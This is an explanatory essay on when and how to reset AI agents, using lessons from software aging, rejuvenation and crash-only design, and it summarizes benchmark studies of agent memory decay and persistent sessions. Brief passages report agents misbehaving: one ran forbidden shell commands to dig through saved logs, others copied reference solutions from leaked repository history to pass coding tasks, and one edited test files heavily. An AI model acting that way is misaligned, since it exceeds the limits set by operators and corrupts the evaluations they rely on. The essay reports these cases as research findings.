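# Resetting AI agents: lessons from software rejuvenation and immutable infrastructure

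## What builds up in a running system, and what a reset clears

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, run commands or send messages. Many agents, including coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, now work through task after task in one session instead of starting each from nothing. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes how conversation, notes and files pile up as they do so. The operator has to decide when to start a new session, what it should inherit, and how to check that the new session works. Engineers faced the same decisions with ordinary programs long before language models existed, and they developed two practices in response. Software rejuvenation means restarting a program on purpose before it fails, and immutable infrastructure means replacing a server with a newly built one instead of changing it in place.

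### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defense battery assigned to protect the area did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), attributes the failure to a software fault in the battery's weapons-control computer, which had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

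Once a Patriot radar has detected a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The computer then processes only the radar returns from that region, called the range gate. If the gate shifts by 50 percent or more from its proper place, the battery cannot track the target.

The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary 0.1 has no finite expansion, much as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour and 3.6 million in 100 hours, so the accumulated error was

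0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO put the timing error at 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours of operation, 0.0687 after 20 and 0.3433 after 100. At the speed of a Scud, the 100-hour error shifted the range gate by 687 meters. The battery would have begun to miss its targets at around 20 hours.

The rounding error alone does not explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are short by the same tiny proportion, the difference between them is almost exactly right. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* attributes the failure to cancel at Dhahran to an incomplete software change. When programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a truncated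 time from an accurate one, and the difference contained the entire error accumulated since the battery started up.

The failure therefore required both a flaw in the code and a high clock value. A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but it left the flaw in place. GAO concluded that rebooting every few hours could have prevented any significant shift.

The Army had enough information to tell its crews how often to reboot. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours at each site. US commanders in the Gulf chose not to attach data recorders because they feared they might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders did attach them. On February 11 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time,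 so it would reach the 50 percent limit at 20 hours, but Army officials did not use the data to work out a limit. On February 21 the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could offset the target. The message gave no number of hours, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a Scud altogether. They had released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, a day after the attack.

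### Aging and rejuvenation

Engineers call this kind of decline software aging. A program's error or failure rate rises as it keeps running, even if its code doesn't change, because state builds up inside it. State is whatever the program holds at a given moment, such as the values of its variables, the memory it occupies and the files it has open.

*Software Rejuvenation*, by Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, lists several ordinary causes of slowdowns and crashes, including rounding error, fragmented storage, and corrupt data. A program with a memory leak keeps requesting memory without giving it back, until the machine has none left. A program that never releases its lock on a file can keep other programs from using that file. Each of these problems can do no visible harm for days before it slows the system down or crashes it.

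Not every long-running program ages, though. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that, in a mathematical model of a system under load, the failure rate settles to a constant when there are no resource leaks and rises as leaks accumulate.

If a program is no more likely to fail in its hundredth hour of running than in its tenth, restarting it has no benefit and causes downtime.

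The remedy got its name at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines rejuvenation as gracefully terminating an application and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. The paper considers two situations. A server meant to run continuously can restart when it is least busy, so that few clients notice. A long scientific computation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, which makes it more likely to finish, though the checkpoint is only as clean as the program was when it saved the copy. AT&T used rejuvenation in a system that collected billing data. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan give the example of the Apache web server, which kills and recreates its processes after they have served a certain number of requests. Because every restart causes some downtime, Huang and colleagues also derived conditions under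 which rejuvenation is worthwhile.

### Faults that a restart cures

Restarting doesn't fix a fault that recurs on every retry. Other faults depend on passing conditions, such as two operations happening in an unlucky order or a counter overflowing, and these usually don't recur if the operator reinitializes the program's state and tries again. Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, made this distinction standard. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), he called the first kind "Bohrbugs", after the solid atom of Niels Bohr's model, and the second "Heisenbugs". He conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing and months of use have already exposed the Bohrbugs.

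Gray's evidence was a single log study. Each process in Tandem's spooler, a program that queues output for devices such as printers, had a partner. When a process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among 132 software faults on several dozen systems.

That ratio comes from only one program by one manufacturer. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan cite another study of Tandem systems in which 70 percent of failures were transient. Operators who rely on restarts would do better to count failures in their own systems than to use either figure.

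Aging faults fit awkwardly into Gray's scheme. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan point out that some of them are repeatable. For example, a program may leak the same amount of memory on every run and crash at the same point. Gray's test would class that fault as a Bohrbug, yet a restart still postpones the failure because it frees the leaked memory. The Patriot fault behaved in the same way. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) instead classifies faults by whether their effects depend on the surrounding system. It says that a new or modified execution environment can often treat those that do, including aging faults. The decision to restart therefore depends on whether the restart changes something that contributes to the failure. If a newly started program fails at once on the same input, somebody has to fix the code.

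Spinellis objects to regular restarts even where they work. He argues that they hide latent bugs, and that developers who rely on them will end up with more bugs and more complicated failures. He accepts retrying a failed operation, provided that a log alerts the maintainers. His objection is a good one against restarts that destroy the evidence, but a restart doesn't have to destroy it. In Gray's timeline of a typical 90-minute outage, the operator spends about five minutes saving a snapshot of the system's state for later analysis before restarting anything. At Dhahran, a fix already existed, and reboots would have kept the battery usable until it arrived.

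Immutable infrastructure goes further than a restart. Operators never modify a running server. For any upgrade, they build a new server with an automated process and throw the old one away. Fowler (2013), in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, recommended the practice as a way to deal with old servers that are full of hurried, undocumented fixes and that everyone is afraid to touch.

### The parts of an AI agent

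Restarting a conventional program clears most of what it held in memory. An agent keeps its state in several places, and resetting one can leave the others unchanged.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to text. Most deployed agents run with frozen weights, which do not change with use. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) observes that such an agent can improve only through the state it retains. That state can also make the agent worse. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) treat the deployed agent as a model together with its memory and surrounding software, whose effective state keeps changing even when the weights do not.

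The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning accumulate there. *KVMem* (2026) notes that repeated file reads, logs and edits in a realistic coding project can exhaust a window of 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Memory files hold notes for later sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds: CLAUDE.md files, where people write instructions, and auto memory, where the model writes its own notes based on users' corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, both load at the start of every conversation.

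The workspace, which is the set of files that the agent reads, edits and creates, can preserve a mistake just as a memory file can. In one of Froger and colleagues' test sequences, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking the limit. Across 1,574 runs, tasks that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for tasks whose scripts checked whether they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

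The harness is the software that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and stores its state. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates the harness from the session log, which records every event and never overwrites one, and from the sandbox, where the agent runs code and edits files.

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that some frameworks keep no state, some hold it in memory for a single session, and others write it to files or databases. We therefore can't tell what a restart clears until the agent's operator specifies what survives.

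### What each operation clears

An agent reset ends an agent's session and starts a new one with an empty context window. The old session often leaves a handoff of notes or files for the new one. Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary so that the same session can continue. According to Anthropic, a reset gives the agent a "clean slate" and compaction does not, but a reset requires a handoff that contains enough for the next agent to pick up the work.

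The table compares these two with restarting only the harness and with a full replacement, which is a new session in a newly built sandbox with no memory files carried over. The entries apply to a harness that saves its session log elsewhere.

| Part | Harness restart | Compaction | Agent reset | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Reloads from the log | Summary replaces earlier conversation | Starts empty | Starts empty |
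| Memory files | Stay | Stay | Stay | Go |
| Workspace | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Harness | New process, same code | No change | No change | New copy |
| Weights | No change | No change | No change | No change |

None of these resets changes the model's weights, so any tendencies it acquired in training will remain in the new session.

Restarting the harness does not necessarily clear the conversation, and this is where intuition from ordinary software misleads most. In Anthropic's hosted service, a new harness that takes over from a crashed one fetches the session log and resumes from the last event. This works very well for crash recovery. But if the problem is in the conversation, such as a false conclusion the model reached an hour ago, the new harness will load it again. A harness that holds the conversation only in its own memory would lose all of it on restart, both the errors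 and the useful context.

Compaction clears only part of an agent's context. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The harness then rereads up to five recently modified files. For files over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the location. It also reloads the project's main instruction file, but not rules that had loaded only because the agent opened a particular file. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must persist into the main file.

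Material that compaction removes from the context window may still be on the disk. In an experiment in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited files for sixteen rounds in one session, with repeated compactions. The experiment tracked ten facts from the start of the conversation, and each summary kept either all ten or none. In the closing phase, the agent had no memory files, so it searched the harness's saved logs and tool results for the missing facts. It used 38 shell commands for the search, although every prompt had forbidden this. An operator who wants to keep old material out of an agent's reach therefore has to deal with the logs as well as the context window.

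An agent reset has a similar limit. A new Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, but the memory files load into it before the user types anything, and the workspace remains as the last session left it. The contacts script would survive the reset and mislead the new session as it misled the later tasks in the old one.

Full replacement would remove the script, as long as nobody copied it into the new sandbox, but it would not change data stored outside the agent. Froger and colleagues' simulated assistants worked with email, calendars and contacts that persisted from task to task, along with any errors in them. A new agent connected to the same accounts would find the wrong appointment still in the calendar.

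## Measuring whether a system gets worse the longer it runs

A scheduled reset can reduce failures only if the system's hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, rises with running time or load. A count of failures can't show whether it does, because the count grows even when the rate is constant. An agent that always fails one task in twenty will have failed about once after 20 tasks and about five times after 100, but a new session would fail just as often. If an agent improves as it gets to know a project, regular resets will make it fail more. Operators therefore have to compare the failure rate early and late in a session before they decide what to clear or when.

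### Trends in servers

A crash log shows when a machine stopped, but not how its condition changed beforehand. In *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues therefore monitored UNIX workstations at Duke University while they were still working. Every 15 minutes for about 53 days, they recorded free memory, swap space (disk space used as extra memory) and other resources.

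Such readings rise and fall with the working day, which can hide a slow trend or mimic one. The group therefore used the seasonal Kendall test, which compares every pair of readings from the same time of day, scores +1 if the later reading is higher and −1 if it is lower, and adds up the scores. Without a trend, the scores roughly cancel. To estimate a trend's steepness, they used Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all those pairs, because a few extreme readings change a median very little.

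From the slope they calculated an estimated time to exhaustion, which is the remaining amount of a resource divided by the rate at which the machine is using it up. A workstation named Jefferson started with about 67,639 kilobytes of free memory and lost 972 a day:

67,639 ÷ 972 ≈ 70 days.

The test showed a significant trend in all 18 listed combinations of machine and resource, but some of those trends hardly matter. Jefferson's table of open files was also growing, but at that rate it would take about 14 years to fill. With thousands of readings, a trend test can detect changes far too small to cause a failure, so an operator needs an estimate of when the resource will run out as well as the test result.

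The forecasts were weak. Four other workstations had 12 outages in total during the study, and Garg and colleagues concede that their estimates do not fully explain when machines failed. A straight-line trend leaves out sudden bursts of use and how one resource affects another.

It also treats a busy day and an idle one alike. In *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova argue that idle software is unlikely to age, and that failure rates should depend on processing time instead of total time. They took the longest stretch without a reboot or failure from more than three months of readings on one workstation, and sorted it into eight workload states using measures such as the number of system calls. Swap use grew by roughly 90 to 120 kilobytes every ten minutes in two states, and by less than one kilobyte in the other six.

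Taking workload into account cut the estimated time until swap space ran out from 2,276 days to 454, and the estimate for free memory from 61 days to 50. Trivedi and colleagues prefer the shorter estimates because machines had run out of resources much earlier than the time-based method predicted. However, the workload-based slopes are less certain, and the 95 percent interval for free memory includes the possibility that it was not declining.

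### Programs written by language models

Language models now write servers of this kind, and researchers have begun to test whether those programs get worse the longer they run. The programs are conventional software, not agents, so the same methods apply directly.

*Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) tested four web services created with Bolt, a tool that generates complete applications from a prompt. One merged images into a GIF, one managed credit card passwords, one monitored processes, and one checked whether other services were online. After the services passed functional tests, a load generator sent them requests for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four, by about 1.5 gigabytes in the credit card service. Response time rose in two and fell in two.

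*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of twelve programs, each run for 48 hours. Bolt wrote four services in JavaScript, ChatGPT wrote the same four in Python, and Gemini wrote them in Rust. Memory use rose significantly in eleven of the programs. Response time rose in eight, in one case because of a single spike, and throughput (requests completed per second) fell in seven.

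Memory use grew slowly in the eleven programs, by between 1.3 and 4.4 megabytes an hour. At the fastest rate, filling the test machine's 16 gigabytes from empty would take about five months. Memory use in the JavaScript credit card service grew about one-twentieth as fast as in its 2025 counterpart. The 2026 test left ten times as long between requests, and this lighter load may account for part of the difference. Differences in the generated code may account for the rest.

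Neither test proves that the programs leak memory, because the researchers measured memory use for the whole operating system, which includes caches that grow in normal operation. Reviewers found plausible causes in the code of some programs. The Python credit card service, for example, kept a table in memory and never deleted anything from it. But the process monitor written in Rust got worse on all three measures, and the reviewers found nothing in its code that would accumulate.

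Santos and colleagues also ran three human-written Python services under the same load, and memory grew faster in each than in its generated counterpart. The human-written services were only rough equivalents, so the comparison doesn't show whether generated or human-written code ages faster. It is worth running a new service under load for days before relying on it, because functional tests that finish in minutes will not reveal slow memory growth.

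### AgingBench

Memory use and response time are poor guides to the quality of an agent's answers, because an agent can respond quickly, on a machine with plenty of free memory, and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to measure how well an agent's answers hold up as its stored memory grows.

Each test history is a series of dated conversations between a user and an assistant in which the researchers planted facts. For example, the user mentions a library membership number, 46912, and later conversations include the numbers of an uncle and a cousin. After every session, a memory system updates its store. At set checkpoints, a model answers questions from that store, and a program compares the answers with a key. The main experiments cover 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, with all the basic facts planted in the first eight. Other experiments run to 200 sessions and about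 444,000 tokens. The researchers made more than 400 runs in all, with ten memory systems and six models.

They distinguish four mechanisms of aging and score each one separately:

- Compression aging occurs when a memory system drops a detail while summarizing or rewriting. The score is the share of planted facts missing from memory at the end.
- Interference aging occurs when similar entries crowd out a fact that is still stored. The score is the fall in accuracy, between session 8 and session 50, on facts that remain in memory.
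- Revision aging occurs when a value changes and the agent gives an old version. The score is the share of changed values for which it does so.
- Maintenance aging occurs when an operation on the agent, such as replacing its model, removes knowledge it already had. The score is the extra share of stored facts lost, compared with an otherwise identical run without the operation.

The table gives the losses for six of the ten systems when the model gpt-6-luna both maintained the memory and answered the questions. Zero means no loss and 1 means total loss. A negative number in the last column means replacing the model preserved facts.

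| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Stores every exchange and searches for relevant ones | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | Model edits its own notebook | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | Model rewrites one summary after each session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarizes the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
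| MemoryOS | Files exchanges under topics and a user profile | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short entries and plans its searches | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Systems that keep everything tend to return outdated values, while systems that keep rewriting a short summary lose facts that never changed. The two summarizing systems lost facts partly because their summaries were limited to about 2 percent of the words in the original history.

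The model matters as much as the design. With the older gpt-4o-mini, the self-managed notebook lost 76 percent of its facts, compared with 9 percent here. Zhu and colleagues also tested models with the entire history in the context window and no memory system. The strongest models hardly declined at simple recall over this length of history. At session 50, gpt-6-luna still scored 94 percent on the basic facts and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 97, while gpt-4o-mini had fallen from 93 percent to 8 percent.

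They did much worse when they had to work something out from many updates. With the full 200-session history in view, gpt-6-luna had to count how many different values an item, such as the user's coworking space, had taken. It was right 92 percent of the time when there were 6 values and 6 percent of the time when there were 30. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such totals in a structured record that the system updates with each change.

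### Locating the fault

An agent can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, because it failed to find the fact, or because it misread what it found. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues repeat each question with parts of the memory system replaced by an oracle, a stand-in that always supplies the relevant material. They measure accuracy under three conditions:

- A₁: the agent works as deployed.
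- A₂: an oracle retrieves the relevant entries from the agent's own store.
- A₃: an oracle supplies the relevant passages from the original conversations.

The differences give the error at each stage:

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose an agent scores 60 percent as deployed, 85 percent with perfect retrieval and 97 percent with the original passages. Retrieval then accounts for 25 points of error, writing for 12 and use for 3. The oracle supplies competing values along with the correct one, so the model still has to choose between them. For systems that put their whole memory into the prompt and have no retrieval step, the researchers check whether the memory text contains the correct value.

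The distinction affects which repairs work, as one question shows. A user had said that a budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentioned that Alex's app, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's own app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Better search would fix this error in three of them, including Naive RAG, because they answered correctly once an oracle retrieved the right entries from their stores. Naive RAG's search had found both banks but missed the passages that showed whose app CoinWatch was. Better search would not help the other three, which needed the original conversations because they had dropped ZephyrBank or stored it without its link to PennyTrack.

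When given clean evidence, the model failed to use it at most 3 percent of the time at session 50 for each system the researchers examined. When the same evidence was mixed into the material the agent had actually retrieved, the error for one system, Mem0, rose from 4 percent at session 8 to 20 percent at session 50. Zhu and colleagues treat these error profiles as a guide to which stage needs repair, not as exact measurements of cause.

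### Why wrong answers stay fluent

A lost fact is harder to notice than a crashed server because the agent usually still writes a good sentence. The model bases its reply on whatever text the memory system supplies. If the search returns a cousin's membership number, the reply has the right form and nothing in the context marks it as wrong. In the tests of Naive RAG with gpt-4o-mini, accuracy fell as similar entries built up, but the model rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave somebody else's value. The prompt demanded only a name or number, which discouraged the model from declining, so a deployed agent might decline more often.

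The errors were no easier to see when the requests were realistic. Zhu and colleagues turned their questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist, whose name the agent had to remember. Accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. Most of the failed drafts looked complete but left out the name, used a placeholder or named the wrong person. The agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of failures.

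To detect this kind of aging, operators therefore have to ask the agent about information it should have retained and check its answers against a separate record. They cannot rely on complaints, refusals or error messages to reveal it.

### When maintenance causes the loss

Routine upkeep can also damage an agent's memory. In one AgingBench history, gpt-4o-mini kept a notebook that correctly named the user's favorite cosmetics brand, although it described the brand as a store. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which named the brand. By session 35, the agent was naming brands associated with the user's friends and colleagues instead.

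Replacing the model that maintains a memory can have a similar effect. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues handed each memory store to another model from the same family, while the original model kept answering the questions. Notebooks written by gpt-6-luna lost an extra 18 percent of their stored facts by session 50 when gpt-4o-mini took them over. When gpt-6-luna took over notebooks from gpt-4o-mini, the change saved 21 percent.

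However, an upgrade is not always safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved facts fairly well in the Consolidating system, but when the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced it, an extra 64 percent of the stored facts disappeared. The store moves toward what the new model would have kept, and Haiku 5.5 kept very little in that system even when it had maintained the memory from the start. Memory systems that retain raw exchanges or separate entries barely changed under any replacement.

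These figures vary widely between histories, and the histories are synthetic. Even so, the figures give operators a reason to copy a memory store before changing the model that rewrites it, and to test recall before and after the change.

### The same tasks in fresh and persistent sessions

AgingBench shows error rates rising with use, but that alone doesn't justify a reset, because a new agent with an empty memory would know none of the planted facts. To judge a reset, we need to compare an agent's performance on the same task in an old session and a new one.

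Froger and colleagues ran this comparison on two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 tests assistants on a simulated smartphone, with separate sets of tasks for finding information (Search) and taking actions (Execution). SWE-Bench Pro tests whether coding agents can fix real issues in software repositories. Each agent attempted every task both in a fresh session and in a persistent session with a sequence of up to 20 GAIA2 tasks or 40 coding tasks. The researchers repeated each GAIA2 task five times and each coding task three times in both conditions.

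The table shows how the persistent session changed the results, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in average success, and the second is the change in all-run consistency, the share of tasks the agent solved in every run.

| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.4 / −1.2 | −3.0 / −6.3 | −0.8 / −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −0.2 / −7.6 |
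| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 / −16.3 | −6.3 / −8.4 | −6.1 / −10.7 |

On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their fresh-session results, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Fresh-session scores would not have predicted the difference, since the three models were within four points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro.

Consistency fell in eight of the nine cases, even where average success hardly changed. This is probably because fresh runs all start from the same clean state, whereas each persistent run reaches a task with a different history. The share of tasks solved at least once barely changed, so persistence seldom made a task unsolvable, but it made success less reliable, which matters to anyone who will run the task only once.

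Models in persistent sessions also produced 20 to 60 percent fewer output tokens per task, but they had longer histories to read, so the total cost fell by less. On the coding tasks, they inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could skip this work because their session history already covered the repository. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort further and made broad edits early. It edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

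The contacts script described earlier is a small example of the same tradeoff. Reusing it saved work, but each reuse carried its unchecked limit into another task.

### A drop or a slope

These results show that persistence can do harm, but not all of them show that the harm grows as a system runs longer. On GAIA2, the models began to use less effort at the second task, when their context windows were far from full. Froger and colleagues found no clear relation there between a task's position in the sequence and the change in performance.

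Periodic resets make sense when the performance gap between old and new sessions keeps widening as a session runs. If performance drops at the second task and then stays level, a reset every ten tasks will improve only the first task after each reset. To avoid the drop, the operator would have to start a fresh session for every task and lose all the savings from reuse.

A widening gap did appear in a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B. As the sequence went on, it solved fewer of the coding tasks, submitted more empty solutions, and almost stopped running tests. Over the whole set, it solved 45.8 percent of tasks in fresh sessions and 25.6 percent in persistent ones.

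Every model also did worse when more history stayed in the context window, so a bigger window is no substitute for clearing old material. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the harness repeatedly summarized older conversation during the coding sequences. The researchers then raised the limit to a million tokens, which let a session keep up to about 900,000 tokens of unsummarized history. With the larger window, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its fresh-session result, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points below.

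On GAIA2, a very small context window of 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and reduced success by 2 to 12 points, even in fresh sessions. Summaries also made DeepSeek v4 Pro less efficient in the coding sequences. Just before a summary, it used 29 percent of the output tokens it needed in fresh sessions. Just afterward, it used 46 percent, with no measurable gain in success, evidently because it had lost some of the information that was saving it work.

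### Training without resets

Most agents learn from isolated tasks, each with an empty history, so they get little practice at handling what earlier tasks leave behind. Froger and colleagues tried to provide that practice with Sequential RL, or Seq-RL. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

Training began from saved sessions of about 100,000 tokens, in which an untrained copy of Muse Glimmer-30B had already worked through a series of tasks and failed most of them. The model then attempted six more tasks in a row. Its reward for each task gave 85 percent of the weight to that task's result and 15 percent to the average result of the tasks after it, so the model had some incentive to leave its files and context in good order.

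The model's average reward rose by 91 percent during training in this setting, compared with 3 percent when it practiced the same tasks in isolation. The training tasks all resembled GAIA2, but the benefit carried over to coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, Seq-RL reduced the gap between fresh and persistent sessions from 20.2 points to 6.0, while training on isolated tasks left a gap of 21.9. After Seq-RL, the model also ran tests more than twice as often in persistent sessions.

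Most of the gain in accuracy came from training with long histories. Training the model on single tasks that each followed a saved session shrank the coding gap to 6.3 points, almost as small as with the full method. Training it on six tasks in a row mainly reduced output tokens, by 21 to 41 percent.

The experiment involved only one model, and a gap of six points remained, but it suggests that agents' need for resets depends partly on their training. Operators who switch models should therefore measure the decline again.

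### Drawing a degradation curve for one agent

An operator can use a degradation curve to see how a particular agent will behave with its own tools and memory, which published averages can't show. The curve plots a measure of performance against the amount of work done since the last reset.

Andrzejak and Silva give a procedure for servers in *Deterministic Models of Software Aging and Optimal Rejuvenation Schedules*. They first choose an indicator, such as the most requests a server can handle per second, and a "work metric", such as the number of requests served since the last restart. They repeat the experiment several times under the same conditions and plot the indicator against the work metric for each run. If the curves differ, they try another work metric or conclude that the method doesn't suit the system. If the curves agree, they average them, fit a smooth line and test statistically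 whether any run departs from it by more than a chosen tolerance.

Measuring an agent also requires controlling for task difficulty. If the later tasks happen to be harder, success will fall even if the agent hasn't changed. Froger and colleagues' design removes this problem by pairing every task in the long session with the same task in a fresh session. The operator can then plot the difference in success between the two.

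The operator would collect tasks from the agent's normal work whose results a program can check, run them in sequence several times from a clean start, and also run each one separately. They would record consistency as well as average success, and add a few questions about facts from early in the session. If the gap between the sequential and separate results grows as the session goes on, the operator can use it to set a reset interval. There is no reason to reset for reliability if the gap stays near zero.

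Detecting a small decline takes many runs. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 6.3 points on 95 GAIA2 Execution tasks with five attempts at each, but the margin of error was 7.5 points. A few dozen tasks are enough to detect a collapse like Muse Glimmer's, but not a decline of a few points.

Performance that improves over a run should also be checked, because the agent may be exploiting a flaw in the test. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a configuration error let coding agents see hidden parts of a repository's history. Agents in persistent sessions learned to copy the reference solutions from that history and reached 100 percent success by the third task. Agents in fresh sessions never did this, because each reset erased the discovery.

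Whether a pattern appears can depend on the work metric. Elapsed hours were right for the Patriot battery, because its error grew with every tick of its clock. They are less suitable for an agent with frozen weights, which has the same context and memory after sitting idle overnight. Its information may have gone out of date, for example if somebody moved a meeting, but a reset won't correct that unless the new session checks the calendar.

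Two experiments found declines that a plot against hours or sessions would not have shown. Froger and colleagues kept the number of coding tasks the same and raised the limit on retained history, and success fell. Zhu and colleagues kept the number of sessions at 200 and varied how often certain facts changed. Naive RAG gave the current version of a fact 97 percent of the time when there were 6 versions, but only 32 percent of the time when there were 30. Its accuracy on facts that never changed stayed at 96 percent or above.

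An operator can't know in advance which count will matter for a given agent, so it makes sense to log several for every task, including tokens in the context window, tasks completed, compactions and memory updates, along with the time. Plotting the results against each of these then shows which gives the most consistent curve from run to run.

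## Deciding what a reset discards and what it keeps

A degradation curve can show an operator that an agent needs a reset, but not how much the reset should clear. The new session will inherit the problem if the reset clears too little, or have to redo good work if it clears too much. Engineers who run web services face the same choice whenever a server crashes, and many settle it in advance by deciding where to store each kind of data.

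### Software that can stop at any moment

Suppose an online shop's server process keeps customers' shopping carts in its own memory. A crash would erase them. If the process stored the carts in a database and fetched the right one for each request, the operator could kill it and start another without losing the carts. Engineers call a process stateless when it holds nothing that has to outlast the current request.

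In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) applied this idea to whole Internet services. A crash-only program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering from a crash. They argue that every program needs code to cope with crashes, because nobody can build a system that never crashes. Once a program has that code, a separate orderly shutdown procedure makes it more complicated and no safer.

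A clean restart can take longer than a restart after a crash. In a casual comparison, Candea and Fox found that a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and start again, but 75 seconds to come back after a crash. A Windows XP machine took 61 seconds for the clean restart and 48 seconds after a crash. Neither machine lost important data.

Designers often keep an orderly shutdown because it lets the program run faster the rest of the time. Many UNIX file systems, for example, hold recent changes in memory because writing each one to disk immediately is slow. A clean shutdown writes these changes to disk, but a crash leaves the disk inconsistent and in need of a long repair, which sometimes fails. Candea and Fox would give up some speed to avoid this.

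In return, the operator can stop the program from outside, such as by telling the operating system to kill it, even when the program's own code has gone wrong. Recovery code should also become more reliable, because it runs at every start instead of only in emergencies.

To build such a program, designers have to sort its data by how long it must last. A shop has to keep customer accounts and orders for years. It needs search results only while the customer is refining them. It can lose its web cache at any time, because it can rebuild the contents from other sources. Candea and Fox would put each kind of important data in a store designed for it and leave only logic in the program. The stores have to survive crashes too, or the problem just moves from the program to the stores.

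A crash also interrupts requests, and the new process can safely repeat only some of them. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Viewing a shopping cart is idempotent, but charging a credit card is not. Candea and Fox therefore want every request to include a label showing whether it is safe to retry. If it isn't, the system has to undo the first attempt, compensate for it or continue despite the inconsistency.

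### Microreboots on an auction site

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, tested the design on eBid, an auction site modeled on eBay. They built it from small components, each with one job, such as displaying an item or registering a user. A database held the accounts, items and bids, and a separate store called FastS held each user's login and current selections. A microreboot destroys one component, releases its memory and other resources, and restarts it while the rest of the site keeps running.

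The researchers injected faults while simulated customers browsed and placed bids. To catch subtle errors, they also sent every request to a healthy copy of the site and compared the two answers. A recovery program first microrebooted the suspect component. If that didn't help, the program restarted progressively larger parts, up to the operating system, and finally alerted a person.

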